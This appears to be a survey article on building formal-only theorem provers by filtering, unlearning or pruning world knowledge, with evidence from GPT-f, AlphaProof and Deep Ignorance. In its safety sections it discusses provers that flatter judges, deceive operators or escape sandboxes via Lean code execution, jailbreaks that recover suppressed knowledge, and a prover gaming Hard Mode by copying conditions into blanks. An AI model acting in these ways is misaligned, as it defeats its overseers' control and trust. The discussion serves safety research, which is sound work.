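# Stripping world knowledge from general models to build formal-only reasoners

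## What a formal-only reasoner is and why someone would want one

A formal-only reasoner is a language model that can write mathematical proofs for a computer to check but lacks knowledge of people and the world. Capable language models usually have that knowledge too, because their developers train them to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous mixture of web pages, books, computer code and conversation. They learn history, medicine, gossip and sales technique along with mathematics. A general model is a language model trained on such broad text, with no knowledge removed. Anyone who wants a formal-only reasoner must either avoid that mixture from the start or remove the unwanted knowledge afterwards.

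Some developers want something similar for reasons of cost. They suspect that a model uses most of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, to store facts, and they want a smaller model that reasons well and looks facts up when it needs them. Their aim is different, because removing facts from a model doesn't protect anyone if the model can look them up. The people who want a model to lack the knowledge altogether are mostly concerned with safety, and their argument starts from an unusual property of formal proofs.

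### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean or Isabelle, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. The user writes both the claim and the proof in a formal language that looks more like code than prose. *Training a Peano policy without trusting it*, which describes a small system for training a model to write proofs, includes an example that fits on two lines:

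```
theorem:  forall n. n + 0 = n
proof:    intro n;  rewrite PA3;  refl
```

The top line is the claim that adding zero to any natural number gives the same number back. The three instructions below it are the proof. "intro n" picks an arbitrary number n, which leaves n + 0 = n to show. "PA3" is one of the Peano axioms, the basic assumptions from which this system builds arithmetic, and it lets the proof replace n + 0 with n. The remaining goal is n = n, and "refl" closes any goal whose two sides are identical. If someone tried the same instructions on the false claim n + 1 = n, the proof would fail at the "PA3" step because there is no "+ 0" to replace.

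The system uses the instructions to build a certificate, a complete record of the proof's inferences. A small core program called the kernel then checks the certificate against the original theorem. The check is the same whether the instructions came from a professor, a student or an untrusted neural network. A bad author can waste computing time but cannot get a false theorem accepted, provided the kernel has no bug and the axioms do not contradict one another.

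The user also has to read the theorem, because a proof assistant cannot check whether a formal statement captures what its author meant. Someone who defines a gradient incorrectly can get a valid proof about the wrong thing.

Mathematicians long used proof assistants mainly as a last step, to check their work once the creative part was over (Asterisk, *Automating Math*). Provers, which are models trained to write proofs for a proof assistant, change that order. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language, and it translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof there. Its maker, Axiom Math, told Axios that five leading journals had accepted its proofs, each with an article written by humans. That is the company's own account, but it shows that people already want machine-written proofs,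 regardless of the safety argument.

### What remains to fear once the proof is checked

The kernel checks only the proof, not the model that wrote it. A prover built from a general model may also know how people argue, what flatters them, and how computer systems fail. It could give a sound proof with a misleading explanation of what the proof is good for. It could also use its access to the proof assistant to attack the machine they both run on.

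Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described this worry in general form in *Thoughts on Human Models*. By a human model they mean anything in an AI system that represents what people want, approve of or are likely to do. They ask the reader to imagine a system that designs mass transit for a new city. Its builders run it on invented data, and the designs look reasonable and come with good arguments. If the system has learned what people approve of, it may have fitted its designs partly to its judges, and a design that merely looks good may be easier to produce than one that is good. The builders' favourable impression is better evidence that the designs are good if the system knows about transit and nothing about its judges. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the problem with exams, where the mark of a student who practised on old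 papers instead of studying the subject increasingly reflects skill at taking the exam rather than knowledge of the subject.

Formal proof partly avoids this problem because the judge is a kernel, which has no psychology to exploit. The argument still applies wherever a human judges the work, including the wording of the theorem, the choice of definitions and the advice about what to prove next. Kumar and Garrabrant also extend it to things nobody asked the system to do, such as breaking into computers, concealing its intentions or manipulating its operators. A good psychological model of the people involved makes all of these easier.

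Kumar and Garrabrant also point out that an ordinary programming error could reverse the sign of the system's objective, making it work against its builders' goal. If that happens, it is better for the objective to concern abstract puzzles than human preferences, because the very worst outcomes depend on information about what people value. Two further worries are that a system modelling people might contain something that can suffer, and that it might give rise to goal-directed subsystems. These carry less weight here, and Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises the second risk only slightly.

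### The argument for ignorance

Under a proposal called STEM AI, a developer would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal computations to make sure it was not reasoning about anything else. The proposal's advocates accept that a strong enough problem-solver may well acquire goals that conflict with people's. They hope that a model with no understanding of people would be easier to keep from acquiring such goals, and worse at deceiving people if it did. They acknowledge that a model that reasons only about permitted subjects might, while solving a problem, build another model that reasons about forbidden ones.

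The case for withholding world knowledge looks strongest for a model that knows only mathematics, the narrowest kind of formal-only reasoner. In an online exchange about a proof assistant slightly better than any human, defenders of the idea argued that pure mathematics contains too few clues about the physical world for a model to work out that it is running on a computer whose operators can make mistakes. Nobody can deduce the existence of the physical world from the axioms of arithmetic. A model that specialised in algebra would have much less to go on than one that specialised in human biology, which might infer a good deal about its makers. On this view, it hardly matters whether the model becomes an agent with its own plans, as long as it learns in a censored environment.

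Computer code makes this harder, as the defenders admitted. Programs contain many traces of the people who wrote them and the world they were written for, so a training set of mathematics and code would have to be "dehumanized" by removing variable names and similar details. Formal mathematics has a milder form of the same problem. Files in Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, include their authors' names and explanatory comments in English.

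*Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI* proposes training a model with almost no human text. The scheme starts from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and adds a symbol for each common concept. A mathematician writes the definitions but no proofs. A gradient, for example, is defined through limits, limits through real numbers, and so on down to sets. The model then trains on random well-formed statements, which it tries to prove or disprove. Because no person chose these statements, guessing who is asking or why would barely help the model, so training does not push it towards learning about people.

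The scheme then defines computer programs as mathematical objects, using a few rules about how they behave, so that researchers can ask the prover whether program X will do Y. They could ask for short programs that solve a toy problem and about which many short theorems hold. To keep the answers interesting, they would discard theorems that are also true of trivial programs, as well as theorems that a copy of the model with a tenth of the parameters can prove. The hope is that, with some adjustment, the system would produce designs for AI systems along with theorems about them. Researchers would read these but never run the programs with large amounts of computing power. The proposal states that this would not completely solve the problem of making AI safe.

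### Objections and replies

A model that knows nothing about people may still be able to break its software. In the exchange about the mathematics assistant, a critic pointed out that nobody knows how to keep a computer secure even against human attackers. The critic argued that a machine with no knowledge of everyday life could escape the program that contains it, take over the hardware, and infect a developer's laptop when the developer logs in to investigate. The critic added that developers won't keep the machine perfectly sealed, because they will want to measure much more about an expensive training run than its score on a few proofs. The defenders answered that a system with no direct knowledge of its hardware or operators would need far more ability to escape this way than to be a slightly superhuman proof assistant.

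Neither side offered an experiment, and the reply is a guess about how far ability can make up for missing information. Two practical details weaken the reply. Lean is a full programming language, and a Lean file can run code while the proof assistant processes it, so a prover that trains with Lean can learn about its surroundings by trial and error unless its builders prevent this. A builder who extends the formal-logic scheme to questions about programs also teaches the model part of what an attacker needs.

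Another objection is that a system has to know something about people to explain things well to them. A yes or no is enough for users who only want to know whether a theorem is true, but those who want to understand the proof or use it for something need a much richer exchange. Human oversight of how a model thinks, as opposed to what it produces, raises a related difficulty. It might make the system a good deal safer, but it also gives the model a reason to learn what its overseers are looking for.

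One answer is to have a separate general model translate problems from ordinary language, while the prover writes formal proofs for the kernel to check and a person reads the theorem. The prover can then lack world knowledge, but the general model has all the knowledge the prover was meant to lack, and people who have discussed such a pairing tend to see the danger in the general model. AxiomProver does its own translating, so it does not have this division. Even without a translator, some knowledge reaches the prover through the problems because, as Kumar and Garrabrant note, a puzzle carries information about its designer.

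A proof assistant also might not be useful enough to be worth building. The critic in the exchange asked how anyone would use one to do work that saves the world. The defender argued only that a narrow assistant could reach a higher level of mathematical skill than a general system at comparable risk. Kumar and Garrabrant raise the same doubt about their own position, noting that even if someone solved theorem proving, one of their examples, it would still be unclear how to get from there to a better future. STEM AI is somewhat more useful because protein folding and nanotechnology have obvious applications, but a model that cannot think about humans cannot help work out how other AI systems should treat them. It might even make matters worse by supplying powerful technology without matching progress in safety.

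The formal-logic scheme is the most direct attempt at an answer, since it uses the prover to derive theorems about AI designs, which takes no knowledge of the world. The proposal's weakest point is that we don't know how much theorems about toy programs would help us understand the large networks people deploy. There is also a commercial obstacle, because a company that strips its model gives up abilities that its competitors keep. Such a company needs either a comfortable lead or customers who want only proofs, and those customers seem to exist.

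### Starting from nothing or cutting down

A builder who accepts the argument can train on formal data alone. *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024) describes one such system, Minimo, a language model that starts with random weights and no prior knowledge and generates its own problems. Because an untrained model would ordinarily produce gibberish, the system constrains its output to well-formed mathematical propositions. It then searches for proofs in an environment that offers a finite list of possible moves at each step. Many purely random propositions would be too easy or hopeless, so Minimo generates problems meant to be hard for the current prover but still within its reach. These problems have to keep getting harder because the prover learns from every solution. Minimo learns only from the axioms and its own attempts, so it has no knowledge of people to remove.

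The alternative to training from random weights is to remove world knowledge from a general model. This is appealing because someone has already paid for the training, the model can read problems in English, and general text seems to supply part of its skill at proving theorems. But the developer then has to show that the unwanted knowledge is gone, which is hard.

### Terms and methods

Developers make a general model in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, a network with random weights learns to predict text from a huge collection. Fine-tuning then adjusts the resulting weights through much shorter training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

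To remove knowledge from a model, a builder usually needs a forget set, which holds examples of the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which holds examples of the abilities to keep. For a formal-only reasoner, the forget set might contain psychology textbooks, negotiation manuals and guides to network security, while the retain set would consist largely of formal proofs. Some material is hard to place, such as a verified proof that a piece of encryption software works correctly, which belongs to both formal mathematics and computer security.

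Suppressing knowledge stops a model from showing it but leaves it easy to recover from the weights. Removing knowledge makes recovering it about as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it. The two can look identical from the outside, since the model fails questions on the subject either way.

Common safeguards suppress a model's unwanted capabilities without removing them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that this is true of interventions on finished models in general, and that an adversary can bring the capabilities out with some fine-tuning or a jailbreak, a prompt crafted to get around the model's restrictions. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien reports the same weakness in the safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. His work concerned dangerous biology, not theorem proving, but he attributes the weakness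 to knowledge that stays in the weights, and there is no obvious reason to expect a prover derived from a general model to be different.

The relearning test distinguishes knowledge that was removed from knowledge that was only suppressed. A tester fine-tunes the stripped model on the forgotten subject and measures how fast the knowledge returns. That speed needs to be compared with the speed of an oracle model, one trained from the start without the unwanted data. If the oracle needs ten thousand examples to reach a certain score in psychology and the stripped model needs only a hundred, the stripped model had kept most of what it knew. Oracles are expensive because each requires its own pretraining run. O'Brien and his co-workers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text without the dangerous biology, and remarked that few groups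 outside the leading companies do this.

Four methods could produce a formal-only reasoner from general text. Filtering deletes unwanted material from the training data before pretraining, so the model never learns it. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it loses what the forget set contains and keeps what the retain set contains. Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate a general model, the teacher, on formal problems only, in the hope that only the proving skill transfers. Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to contribute little to proofs, which a builder finds by running sample text, the calibration corpus, through the model and recording which parts activate.

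The parts to remove may be layers, single directions in the weights or, in a mixture-of-experts model, whole experts. Experts are parallel subnetworks, only a few of which process each token (a fragment of text). A builder can also arrange pretraining so that the unwanted knowledge collects in parts that are easy to delete. This avoids having to search for those parts later, but it gives up the main advantage of starting from a model that someone else has already trained.

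## What proving skill draws on in a general model

A builder has to know what a prover needs before deleting anything from a general model, and a single competition problem shows that a proof calls on several abilities. Problem 1 of the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, asks for every function f from the integers to the integers that satisfies f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all integers a and b. Before Lean can check anything, somebody has to write the problem in its language, perhaps like this:

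```
theorem imo_2019_p1 (f : ℤ → ℤ)
    (h : ∀ a b, f (2*a) + 2 * f b = f (f (a + b))) :
    (∀ x, f x = 0) ∨ (∃ c, ∀ x, f x = 2*x + c)
```

The second line states the condition on f, and the third gives the answer: either f is zero everywhere, or it doubles its input and adds a constant. Contestants have to find this answer themselves, so whoever wrote the Lean version has already done part of the problem. The translation is also slightly too weak, because it states only that every solution has one of these two forms, not that every function of these forms is a solution.

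The proof needs a plan. Setting a = 0 gives f(f(b)) = 2f(b) + f(0), and setting b = 0 then gives f(2a) = 2f(a) − f(0). Substituting both into the original condition yields f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) − f(0). So f changes by the same amount c each time x increases by 1, and f(x) = cx + f(0). Substituting this formula into the first identity shows that c must be 0 or 2, and that if c = 0, then f(0) = 0 as well.

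Turning a proof plan into Lean requires knowing the language's grammar and the names of useful Mathlib lemmas, and having some experience with tactics, the instructions that make up a Lean proof. For example, the tactic linarith proves many goals that follow from linear equations and inequalities, so an author who knows when to use it can skip a lot of algebra.

This problem doesn't involve people or the physical world, although other olympiad problems involve coins, boxes or dinner guests. A builder can't tell from the proof whether a model learned to plan it partly by reading about subjects other than mathematics.

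### Formal syntax and the library

A network can learn formal grammar and a library of lemmas without any ordinary text. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) describes GPT-f, an early language-model prover for Metamath, a proof assistant in which every step applies an earlier theorem or axiom by substituting terms for its variables. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, GPT-f can apply the rule that if A = B and B = C then A = C. The goal fixes A and C, but the prover has to supply B, and the library's own proof uses 4 + 1 for B. Mechanical search has trouble finding such terms, so Polu and Sutskever used a model that generates text.

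The training data held about 3 million proof steps from 38,000 theorems. A network of 160 million parameters, trained from random weights on formal proofs alone, proved 29% of about a thousand held-out theorems. The best earlier system for Metamath had proved 21%. Minimo, the system from the previous section that invents its own problems, also starts with no human text.

Missing formal skills also seem to take few examples to teach. The largest GPT-f model in this part of the study, with about 700 million parameters, proved 12% of a set of nine-digit additions, which are long and tedious to prove in Metamath. When Polu and Sutskever added 100 machine-generated addition proofs to its training data, it proved 76%. Adding 100 proofs also raised its success rate from 7% to 82% on a type of algebraic identity, but only from 5% to 32% on long division. If stripping a general model damages its command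 of Lean, a builder can probably repair much of the damage by generating more proofs for it to train on, since Lean checks them automatically.

### Meaningful names

Lean libraries contain some ordinary language even where they have no prose. The Mathlib lemma mul_pos states that the product of two positive numbers is positive, and anyone who knows English and some algebra can guess this from the name. The proposal to "dehumanize" training data by removing variable names would take such hints away, so a builder needs to know how much they help a model prove theorems.

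Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, measured this with the Obfuscated Natural Number Game. In the original game, a teaching tool, players build up arithmetic from the Peano axioms in Lean. Li took 68 theorems from it and used a program to scramble the names of every definition, operator, axiom and theorem. The program replaced each character with probability λ^2.5, where the noise level λ ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. At λ = 0.4 it replaces about one character in ten, and at λ = 1 no readable names remain.

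Li gave five models the scrambled definitions, the theorems already proved and the list of permitted tactics, and asked for a short plan in ordinary language followed by Lean code. Each model tried each theorem five times at each noise level. All five took significantly longer as the names changed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li classes as general models, also proved significantly fewer theorems. The reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and the specialised DeepSeek-Prover-V2, showed no significant change in accuracy.

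The lack of a significant change does not show that scrambling had no effect. The statistical test was only for differences in success rates across the noise levels, and GPT-5's result (p = 0.086) was fairly close to the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Li also found that light scrambling sometimes hurt performance more than complete scrambling, perhaps because half-readable names mislead the models. The scrambled theory also still has the structure of ordinary arithmetic, so a model that has seen many proofs about addition might benefit from the resemblance, although Li saw no model refer to Peano arithmetic or translate the names back.

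Li hid names from models that kept everything else they had learned, including the English they wrote their plans in. The experiment supports scrambling names when someone uses a finished prover, though this takes some extra time. It doesn't show whether a model could learn to prove as well from a library whose names were scrambled from the start. That would be harder, because a name like mul_pos also connects a lemma to textbooks that explain it.

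### What ordinary text adds

GPT-f provides the most direct comparison, though it is six years old and concerns Metamath instead of Lean. Polu and Sutskever trained the same network on formal proofs after different kinds of pretraining and counted how many of the held-back theorems it could prove:

| Text read before the formal proofs | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
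| None | 28.96% | 31.58% |
| General web pages | 32.34% | 39.61% |
| General web pages, then computer code | 33.61% | 41.55% |
| General web pages, then code, mathematics papers and a mathematics question site | 34.79% | 42.56% |

For the larger network, pretraining on web pages added 8 points, and further pretraining on code and mathematics added 3. These gains don't show whether a builder could discard the web pages, because the network read only 16 billion tokens of mathematical text, after 260 billion tokens of web pages, and Polu and Sutskever never tried mathematics alone. A model trained only on mathematics might have made most of the same gain, because much of what models first learn from web text, such as copying strings accurately and keeping track of brackets and references, can be learned from any large body of text.

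Polu and Sutskever also suspected that pretraining mostly transfers shallow syntactic features, though they thought the advantage of mathematics over code alone suggested something more elaborate. That advantage was one percentage point for the larger network, or about ten theorems, which is weak evidence. Other changes mattered as much as the choice of text. Two rounds of training on the prover's own attempts raised the larger model's score from 42.56% to 47.21%, and letting it try each theorem 32 times instead of twice added more than 13 points.

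A more recent experiment removed mathematics from the text instead of adding it. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), Zeng, Griffiths and Lake asked whether pretraining on ordinary English helps a small network extend its arithmetic to a number it has never worked with. They filtered a large collection of web pages, keeping only the 45% written entirely in natural language, with no mathematical symbols. They pretrained a network of 124 million parameters, the size of GPT-2, on this text and gave an identical network no pretraining. They then trained both on 10,000 sums such as 4 − 6 − 1 − 4 = −7, in which the digit 0 appeared only at the end of answers like 10.

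Neither network could solve sums involving zero as a number, however long the training ran. Two open models with a billion parameters each also failed after Zeng and colleagues replaced the digits with unfamiliar symbols. When the researchers added some of these sums to the training data, both small networks learned quickly, and the one that had been trained on English learned faster. With 64 such examples, it scored above 60%. Across all the example counts tested, it needed on average 48.5% fewer examples than the other network to reach the same accuracy (confidence interval 41% to 56%).

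So pretraining on text without mathematical notation halved the number of examples the network needed to learn some mathematics. But the text still contained numbers. To keep as many pages as possible, Zeng and colleagues converted numerals below a million into words, so the network had read phrases like "fifty dollars" and "one hundred percent" many times and may have learned a sense of quantity from them. The network without pretraining is also a weak baseline, because it had read nothing. A network that had read the same amount of formal proof might have saved as many examples as the one that read English. And the task was arithmetic with at most four terms, which is far from theorem proving.

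Halving the number of examples needed is a large gain when people have to write them, but it matters less in formal mathematics, where a program can generate problems and the proof assistant can check the solutions.

### Two provers that needed little or no ordinary text

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, shows how much a system can learn from generated examples. It combines a language model with a program that mechanically works out everything that follows from the facts in a diagram. When the program gets stuck, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program continues. The developers trained the language model from scratch on about 100 million synthetic theorems and proofs, with no human demonstrations. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, and Zeng and colleagues note that the developers credited the synthetic data with much of its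 success.

This result is encouraging for a builder, but it covers a narrow domain. Euclidean geometry has a small vocabulary, and the program does all the routine deduction, so the language model has only one task. Nobody has a comparable program that derives all the consequences of a problem in number theory or combinatorics.

AlphaProof, from the same company, covers more of mathematics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, and was pretrained on 300 billion tokens. The supplement gives this amount but not the makeup of the text, so it's unclear from the supplement how much general knowledge went in. Fine-tuning then lasted 500 steps, compared with 3 million in pretraining, and used 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each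 pairing a stage in a proof with the tactic a person used there. Nearly all the specialised skill came from the last stage, reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts problems and its weights are updated according to the results.

In that last stage, DeepMind used a version of Gemini, a general model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof to practice on. Half of the network's attempts were to disprove a statement rather than prove it, so it could learn even from a mistranslated, false one. The network never had to read the English originals, and the general model influenced it only through the choice of problems, the kind of leak that Kumar and Garrabrant described.

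### Planning a proof in words

Many recent provers write a plan in ordinary language before they write Lean, which suggests that a formal-only reasoner might need to keep much of its English. Liang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* that the usual way of training provers damages this planning ability. Developers reward a prover only when Lean accepts the final proof. A prover can often earn that reward by splitting a goal into trivial pieces and using automatic tactics to solve them, so training favours this habit.

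One test compared Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, a Lean prover, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the mathematics model its developers started from. Neither model wrote any Lean. On MATH, a large collection of competition problems, the prover solved 78.7% and the original model 83.6%. On the 2024 AIME, a harder American exam, the prover solved 11.0% and the original model 16.7% with one try per problem. With sixteen tries, the prover solved 40.9% and the original model 46.7%.

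The loss is real but modest, and its cause is less clear than Liang and colleagues suggest. The AIME has 30 problems, so the single-attempt difference is fewer than two problems. The MATH result rests on far more problems and deserves more weight. Any training concentrated on one kind of output might have lowered scores by a few points, whatever the reward, and there is no third model in the comparison to rule that out. The result still matters for stripping a model, because training on Lean reduces some ordinary mathematical skill even when nobody is trying to remove anything. The prover also got much better at proving while it got worse at solving problems in prose, so the two skills are at least partly separate.

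Liang and colleagues' better evidence comes from the 2019 olympiad problem described above. They sampled three attempts by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 671-billion-parameter model that was then among the strongest downloadable provers. One attempt substituted dozens of values into the condition on f, then used Lean's tactics to simplify all the resulting equations. Another asserted that f(x) = 2x + f(0) without arguing that f is linear. None of the three reached the identity f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) − f(0), which the short proof depends on.

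To address this, they divided the work among models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, read the Lean statement and proposed lemmas in Lean without proving them. A smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 7 billion parameters, then made up to 128 attempts at each lemma and discarded those it couldn't prove. The surviving lemmas were used in the final attempt on the theorem. On the 2019 problem, Gemini proposed roughly the chain of identities given above. The method solved five olympiad problems from 2000 to 2024, all outside geometry. At the time, no prover with published weights had been reported to solve any problem from that set.

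Liang and colleagues intended the small prover to write the final proof too, but it tended to start again from scratch instead of using the lemmas, so general models (Gemini and OpenAI's o3) assembled the proof. The small prover was also the bottleneck, as the system solved significantly more problems when the researchers supplied the hardest lemmas by hand or assumed them. The general models therefore planned and assembled the proof, and the specialised model proved the lemmas.

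One of the five problems is evidence that strong provers don't need a general model's breadth. Problem 2 of the 2020 olympiad asks for a proof that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·a^a·b^b·c^c·d^d < 1 whenever a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1. The AlphaProof proof that Hubert and colleagues print is two instructions long. It applies a library lemma, a weighted form of the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, and passes the rest to an automatic tactic with a few well-chosen hints. AlphaProof doesn't draft plans in English. Its network takes the current state of the proof as input, samples a few short tactics, and explores the most promising in a search tree.

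Search on this scale takes a great deal of computing. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof proved 44.8% of a set of olympiad algebra statements with two minutes of computing on one of Google's specialised chips, and 72.6% with 500 chip-days per problem, during which the network kept training on variants of the problem. In number theory the figures were 38.6% and 75.7%. In combinatorics they were only 11.2% and 20.3%, so even that much computing did little to make up for whatever was missing. A builder who removes a model's ability to plan in words can apparently compensate for part of the loss with more computing power in some subjects.

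### Finding the answer and stating the problem

The gap between general models and provers is larger when a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses PutnamBench, a set of 660 problems from a hard American university competition, 340 of which ask contestants to find something before proving it. Most tests of provers put the answer into the Lean statement, as in the example above. Liu and colleagues call this Easy Mode. In Hard Mode, the statement leaves a blank for the answer, and the system has to fill it in and then prove the result.

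GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight general model from OpenAI, correctly answered 265 of the 340 problems in ordinary language. When it could check and correct its own solutions up to 30 times, it correctly answered 293 (86%). Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised prover with 32 billion parameters, proved 43 of all 660 problems (about 6.5%), even with the answers supplied.

These two percentages measure different things. A model can reach a correct answer through a lucky pattern or a flawed argument, while Lean rejects a proof with a single bad step. The problems and their solutions are also online, and Liu and colleagues warn that either model may have seen them in training. But comparing answers with proofs doesn't explain the whole gap. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which human graders accepted over 80% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's full written solutions to PutnamBench problems, while the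 large version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved under 8% of the same problems.

The low scores also come from provers that write whole proofs and get a limited number of attempts. Liu and colleagues themselves report that Seed-Prover, which builds up lemmas and revises its proofs in response to Lean's error messages, proved over half of PutnamBench. With its largest computing budget, AlphaProof proved 35% to 67% of a test set drawn from the same competition, depending on the subject. Feedback and search had closed much of the gap by 2025.

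For a builder, the more useful result from Liu and colleagues comes from removing the general model. In their main system, GPT-OSS finds the answer and writes it into the Lean statement, and Goedel-Prover-V2 writes the proof. The pair solved 36 PutnamBench problems, while Goedel-Prover-V2 alone, given the statements with blanks, solved 23. On a Hard Mode version of miniF2F, an easier and widely used set of 244 problems, the pair solved 201 and the lone prover 57. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to training, since the prover had not been taught to look for answers. When asked for the set of solutions, the lone prover also sometimes copied the problem's own conditions into the blank, which makes the theorem true but useless, so the researchers had to remove such proofs by hand.

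The general model passes the prover only a completed Lean statement, so the arrangement is a workable model for the division between translator and prover in the previous section. But the general model could still steer an ignorant prover, because the general model fills in the blank and so decides what the theorem says.

Translation is the part of proving skill that most plainly needs world knowledge, though it needs less than one might expect. When Liu and colleagues sorted the general model's failures by cause, they found no misreadings among the number theory and algebra problems of the olympiad set FIMO. They found three among combinatorics problems, and letting the model check its own work didn't help. In one, an olympiad problem about moving coins between boxes, the model invented a move that the rules don't allow. Readers of such problems have to fill in how boxes and coins behave.

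Experts also make mistakes when they translate problems into Lean. Liu and colleagues found about 15 errors in the 244 problems of miniF2F and about 20 in the 149 of FIMO, two sets that specialists had written by hand. A typical faulty statement requires a proof that the solutions lie within certain ranges, but not that every number in those ranges is a solution. Catching this kind of error takes mathematical care but no knowledge of people.

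### General and specialised provers

Specialised and general systems have both done well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so a builder can't assume from these results that narrowing a model would lose little. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry, which both write formal proofs, together solved four of that year's six problems, equal to a silver medal. Liu and colleagues recount that most AI systems at the 2025 olympiad had switched to ordinary language, and several reached gold-medal scores. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) says OpenAI's three-person team wanted a model that could handle ambiguity and nuance, and used mathematics as the training ground. The team told Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that it had favoured general-purpose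 techniques over anything built for competitions. Formal systems, including Seed-Prover and Aristotle, also did well enough for medals, but they needed very long searches, and some of their proofs arrived after the deadline.

Formal provers have done well since then. Zeng and colleagues mention that Axiom (maker of AxiomProver) and Harmonic (maker of Aristotle) announced solutions to 8 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam exam, a score that would put a human entrant in the top 1%.

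Specialised provers usually start as general models, so their success doesn't show that a strong prover can do without general knowledge. Kimina-Prover was built from a mathematics model, which was built from a general one. Zeng and colleagues point out that companies don't publish how they train most of the best mathematical systems, so outsiders can't tell how much general text went into them. AlphaGeometry is the clearest case of a strong prover whose language model was trained without general text, but it handles only geometry.

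### What a stripped model must keep

The evidence is firmer for some of these abilities than for others, and the items run roughly from firm to doubtful.

- The grammar of the proof assistant, its tactics, and the ability to read its goals and error messages. A builder can reteach much of this with generated proofs, so some damage here is tolerable.
- The content of the library, meaning what each lemma states and when it applies. Names can be scrambled in use if the builder accepts slower answers, and for a small theory the user can put all the lemmas in the prompt. Whether recall of lemmas and the logic of using them sit in different weights is a question for experiments on pruning.
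- The habit of using a lemma that somebody else supplies. The small DeepSeek prover lacked it, and a prover that works with a separate planner needs it, so the retain set should contain theorems that come with ready-made lemmas.
- The ability to choose intermediate steps, from a term like 4 + 1 to the identity that unlocks an olympiad problem. Given what happened to Kimina-Prover, a retain set made only of Lean proofs would probably erode it, and worked solutions in prose belong there as well.
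- Enough mathematical English to follow those solutions and to write a plan. AlphaProof manages without written plans, but at a price in computing that few builders can pay.
- The ability to find answers, if the prover has to work alone. With a partner that fills in the Lean statement, it can go, and so can the translation of problems about coins and dinner guests.
- Whatever general web text contributed to GPT-f's extra 8 points. Nobody can write examples of it for a retain set, because the comparison doesn't reveal what it was. It could be bookkeeping with symbols, which any large body of text would teach, or it could depend on the same knowledge that the builder wants to remove.

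## Filtering the training data before the model learns

Filtering changes what a network reads during pretraining, so it requires training a new model from random weights. An existing general model can help only indirectly. Its training recipe supplies an architecture, settings and a mixture of text that worked before, and general models can label the data, which no team could do by hand. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2026) copied the architecture of the open model Pythia 6.9B and used another open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to list the words that would flag a document for removal.

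Filtering is less effective if it starts partway through a general model's pretraining, as Glarou and Jaggi note in *DETER* (2026), because the network has already learned from the earlier text. Filtering from the start requires a new training run, which uses most of the computing. Each of O'Brien's models was trained on 550 billion tokens, while the filtering used less than 1% of the computing.

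### Blocking one subject

O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that knew little about dangerous biology. As a harmless stand-in, they used the facts covered by a public test called WMDP-Bio, whose topics include virology and the genetic editing of viruses. They used Llama to extract key terms for a blocklist from 24,453 documents on these topics. A program then searched every training document and accepted any that contained fewer than two of the terms. The rest could go to a classifier, a small network trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to concern the targeted topics. Advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens may trigger the blocklist, but the classifier should accept it.

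The team filtered most of the data with the blocklist alone. For the first 500 billion tokens, they deleted every document it caught, 8.42% of the total. They used the classifier only in a variant called the weak filter, and only for the last 50 billion tokens, a final stage with more scientific and other high-quality text. There it reduced the share of deleted documents from 9.36% to 4.96%, and the team replaced those documents with others that the classifier had approved.

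The filtered models scored at chance on WMDP-Bio questions that offered no answer options, which are harder to guess than multiple-choice questions. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge. The team then tested whether the models could relearn the material by fine-tuning them on the WMDP-Bio documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards added to finished models usually fail within several hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best such safeguards in the comparison. However, they could still use dangerous facts that appeared in a prompt.

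In another test, the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the forbidden subject. The safeguards added to finished models quickly stopped working, and the knowledge returned without being retaught. The filtered models' scores did not change, as one would expect if they had never learned the material.

This result is hard to apply to a formal-only reasoner for two reasons. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens of fine-tuning isn't much, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand. They think the real obstacle for an attacker is obtaining good data, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But novels, news and forum posts are free to download, so someone who wants to teach a prover about people doesn't face that obstacle.

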